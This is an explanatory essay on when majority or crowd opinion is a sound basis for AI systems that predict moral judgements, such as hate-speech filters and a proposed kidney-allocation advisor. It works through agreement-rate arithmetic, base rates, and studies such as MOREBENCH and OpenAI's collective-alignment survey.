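Lay people can broadly agree on a view that ethicists reject. Lay participants wanted age to count, for example, but bioethicists tend to reject this. A team that surveyed only the public would miss the disagreement and list age as uncontroversial.

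Participants then choose between patients whose advantages conflict. For example, one patient may have waited longer, while the other has more years to live. Participants can also flip a coin, which the Moral Machine didn't allow. Their coin flips help to show which differences they consider too small to matter. A computer uses all these choices to build a model of each person's judgements.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal differs most from an ordinary poll in that it would correct the models for three sources of error. To measure the effect of ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and see whether their choices change. To detect confusion, they would vary the number of facts about each patient, from three to six to nine. A participant who gives great weight to alcohol only when there are nine facts may be doing so because they are overwhelmed.

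To reduce bias, the researchers would hide race, wealth and other features that participants call irrelevant. A postal code can still reveal race and wealth, so they would also compare how often the system chooses black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust it if the rates differ.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg model this correction on an argument by Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They cite a 1976 study as confirmation. The correction is supposed to apply people's own standards, so new information counts only if participants also regard it as relevant. This safeguard matters because a researcher who decided alone what people ought to know could steer the "corrected" opinion almost anywhere. It will sometimes be hard to apply. A person who gives alcohol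 more weight when a case includes more facts may be confused, or may reasonably think that alcohol matters more in combination with another fact.

The system would advise the surgeon and leave the decision to him. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that if it had learned from hundreds of his earlier choices and its advice matched his judgement at 3 a.m., he could be more confident. If the advice differed, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there was time. But the system is a model of his own judgements, so a match isn't independent evidence that he is right. It would repeat any prejudice he always has, unless the corrections removed it, though it could catch a mistake he makes only when tired.

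So far, the researchers have early survey results but no measure of how often the system's advice would be right. They say they have not tested all the corrections. An error could lead to a patient's death, and surgeons can rarely move a transplanted kidney to another patient.

### How a change of cases changes the agreement rate

A filter can do well in a test and badly in use even though nothing about the filter has changed. Suppose it gives the same verdict as most ethicists on 95% of ordinary cases and 50% of contested ones. With two possible answers, 50% is what a coin toss would achieve. If *c* is the share of contested cases, the overall agreement rate is

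0.95 × (1 − *c*) + 0.50 × *c* = 0.95 − 0.45*c*.

| Share of contested cases | Overall agreement | Mismatches on ordinary cases, per 1,000 cases | Mismatches on contested cases, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.6% | 49.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 45 | 50 |
| 20% | 86% | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 25 | 250 |

A developer who tests the filter on a set with 1% contested cases will find an agreement rate of about 95%. If 20% of cases are contested in actual use, the rate falls to 86%, and the number of mismatches more than doubles. Most of those mismatches are on contested cases, and the test included very few of them.

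This kind of change is likely because datasets such as ETHICS remove cases on which workers disagree, while the people who use a system may bring it mainly the cases they find difficult. A developer can predict the effect from separate agreement rates for ordinary and contested cases, if they can estimate how common each kind will be, but not from the overall rate alone.

Sending contested cases to a person solves the problem only if the filter can identify them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are contested. If the filter passes on 80% of the contested cases, and 10% of the ordinary ones by mistake, a person has to judge 240 cases. The filter's results for the other 760 match ethicists' judgments 92.6% of the time. If the filter passed on half the cases at random, a person would have to judge 500, and the agreement rate on the rest would still be 86%.

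The cost of errors determines whether the remaining mismatches are tolerable. Suppose that ethicists' verdicts are right and that a person could check each case without error for £1. Using the filter alone then saves money only if its average error costs less than about £18 when 1% of cases are contested, or about £7 when 20% are. Wrongly hiding a joke might cost less than that, but wrongly allocating a kidney never would.

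### Four conditions for relying on the majority

These calculations suggest that majority opinion is enough for a narrow task when someone has measured agreement on the same kind of case, contested cases can be recognised and passed to a person, and errors do little harm and can be reversed. The democratic defence of majority opinion adds a fourth condition, that the people asked should include those affected by the task.

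| Condition | Hate speech filter | Text games | Kidney allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement measured on the same kind of case | Partly, on two collections of posts | Yes, on labelled events in the games | Not yet |
| Contested cases go to a person | Only if the platform employs moderators and the filter can tell when it needs them | Not needed | Yes, the surgeon decides every case |
| Errors are cheap and reversible | Often, if users can appeal | Yes | No |
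| People affected are among those asked | Poorly, since Delphi's data came mainly from educated, white US workers | Nobody is affected | Partly, since few members of the public need a kidney |

"The same kind of case" means a match in subject, format and how common each answer is. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), cites an experiment in which people chose differently when they read a moral dilemma and when they acted it out in virtual reality. In the traffic study, ethicists who read about drivers also reacted differently from those who watched them. Agreement on written cases may therefore not carry over to a system that judges camera footage or drives a car.

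How common each answer is can make a large difference. A filter might catch 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. In a test where half the posts are hateful, about 95% of the posts it flags are hateful. On a platform where only one post in 100 is hateful, 10,000 posts will include 100 hateful ones, and the filter will flag 90 of them. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless posts. Only about 15% of the flagged posts will be hateful, so if the platform deletes everything the filter flags, most of the posts it deletes will be harmless.

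The condition about contested cases is hard to meet automatically, since language models from 2020 were poor at recognising the contested stories in ETHICS. Keeping the full count of answers, as Scruples does, at least gives developers data for training and testing. But the count shows disagreement only among the people asked, so a count of lay people's answers would miss cases where they agree with each other but ethicists disagree with them, as may happen over using age to allocate kidneys.

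Including the people affected doesn't guarantee that their answers will affect the result. Some words are insults when outsiders use them but friendly within a community. If 5% of the people labelling posts belong to that community, the majority label will be the same with or without them. The developers would have to examine that group's answers separately or give them more weight on posts containing such words.

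Whether an error is reversible depends partly on whether anyone can challenge it. Talat and colleagues argue that systems for predicting moral judgements are "unsafe at any accuracy". Such a system can't be held accountable for its decisions, and its moral predictions may be hidden so deep in a larger product that users can't dispute them. Some legal systems give people a right to challenge automated decisions about them, but that right is hard to use if they can't find out what the decision was based on.

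Talat and colleagues' objection is strongest against a filter that relies on Delphi, because a user can't argue with a score derived from 1.7 million judgements about everyday life as they could with a published rule against threats. It applies less to a filter with a written definition of hate speech, crowd labels that apply the definition to examples, and a moderator who hears appeals. Talat and colleagues favour safety features built for a purpose and compare them to seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics. A narrow filter can be similar if its makers don't present it as a judge of right and wrong.

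How much each of the four conditions matters depends on the task. A developer can skip the other three when errors do no harm, as in a game, and simply see what happens. If errors are fatal, meeting those three isn't enough to let the majority decide, though its opinion may still help a surgeon who is free to ignore it.

### Why open-ended moral advice is different

People can ask for moral advice on any subject, and a good reply may be an argument, a question or a suggestion that nobody had considered, so agreement can't be measured on a fixed set of decisions. People also rarely ask about cases with obvious answers. Errors are hard to notice, because someone who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

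*MOREBENCH* (2025) tests how language models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show affection. Its developers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write the scoring criteria. About 64% had doctorates, and the rest had other degrees and relevant professional experience.

Moral dilemmas often have more than one defensible conclusion, so the developers couldn't mark a model's decision as right or wrong, as they could an answer on a mathematics test. They assessed the reasoning instead, and they chose experts because they thought that judging its quality required experienced professionals. For each dilemma, an expert listed at least 20 things that a good answer should include or avoid and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list. The resulting 23,018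 criteria cover matters such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and explains how it weighs them.

The developers also checked whether the criteria favoured one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote a high-quality argument for one choice and others wrote one for the opposite choice. The two sets had nearly the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Under a majority label, one argument in each pair would have been marked wrong.

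This shows that experts can write criteria that don't depend on the verdict, but lay people might be able to do the same. The developers didn't ask any lay people to try, so *MOREBENCH* doesn't compare the two groups. The experts were also a narrow group in some respects, since nearly three quarters were men and more than half came from the United States.

The results suggest that avoiding harm is easier for language models than weighing considerations. The 2025 models in the test met 72% to 86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but 27% to 65% of those about explaining how different considerations fit together. Part of the gap may be because a model can avoid harmful advice by saying very little. Still, a developer could reasonably use crowd judgements to screen out harmful replies and use another standard for good advice.

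### Asking the public about a company's rules

Companies that offer open-ended advice also write general rules for it, and the public can comment on those rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects, without reading the rules. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the rules, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

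Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about what speech is acceptable in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. This is the change-of-cases problem again, since a company that looked only at the 80% would underestimate disagreement about replies on these subjects.

The 80% is also hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of replies that people and the model put in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. The model that applied the rules had already learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's than the rules alone would. The figure also compares the public with one company's rules, so it isn't evidence of how far lay people agree with ethicists.

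OpenAI used the survey to find possible changes, which its staff then reviewed. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way the company wants to keep gathering public feedback. Participants had ranked replies without having to weigh principles against each other, so they could, for instance, favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert advice.
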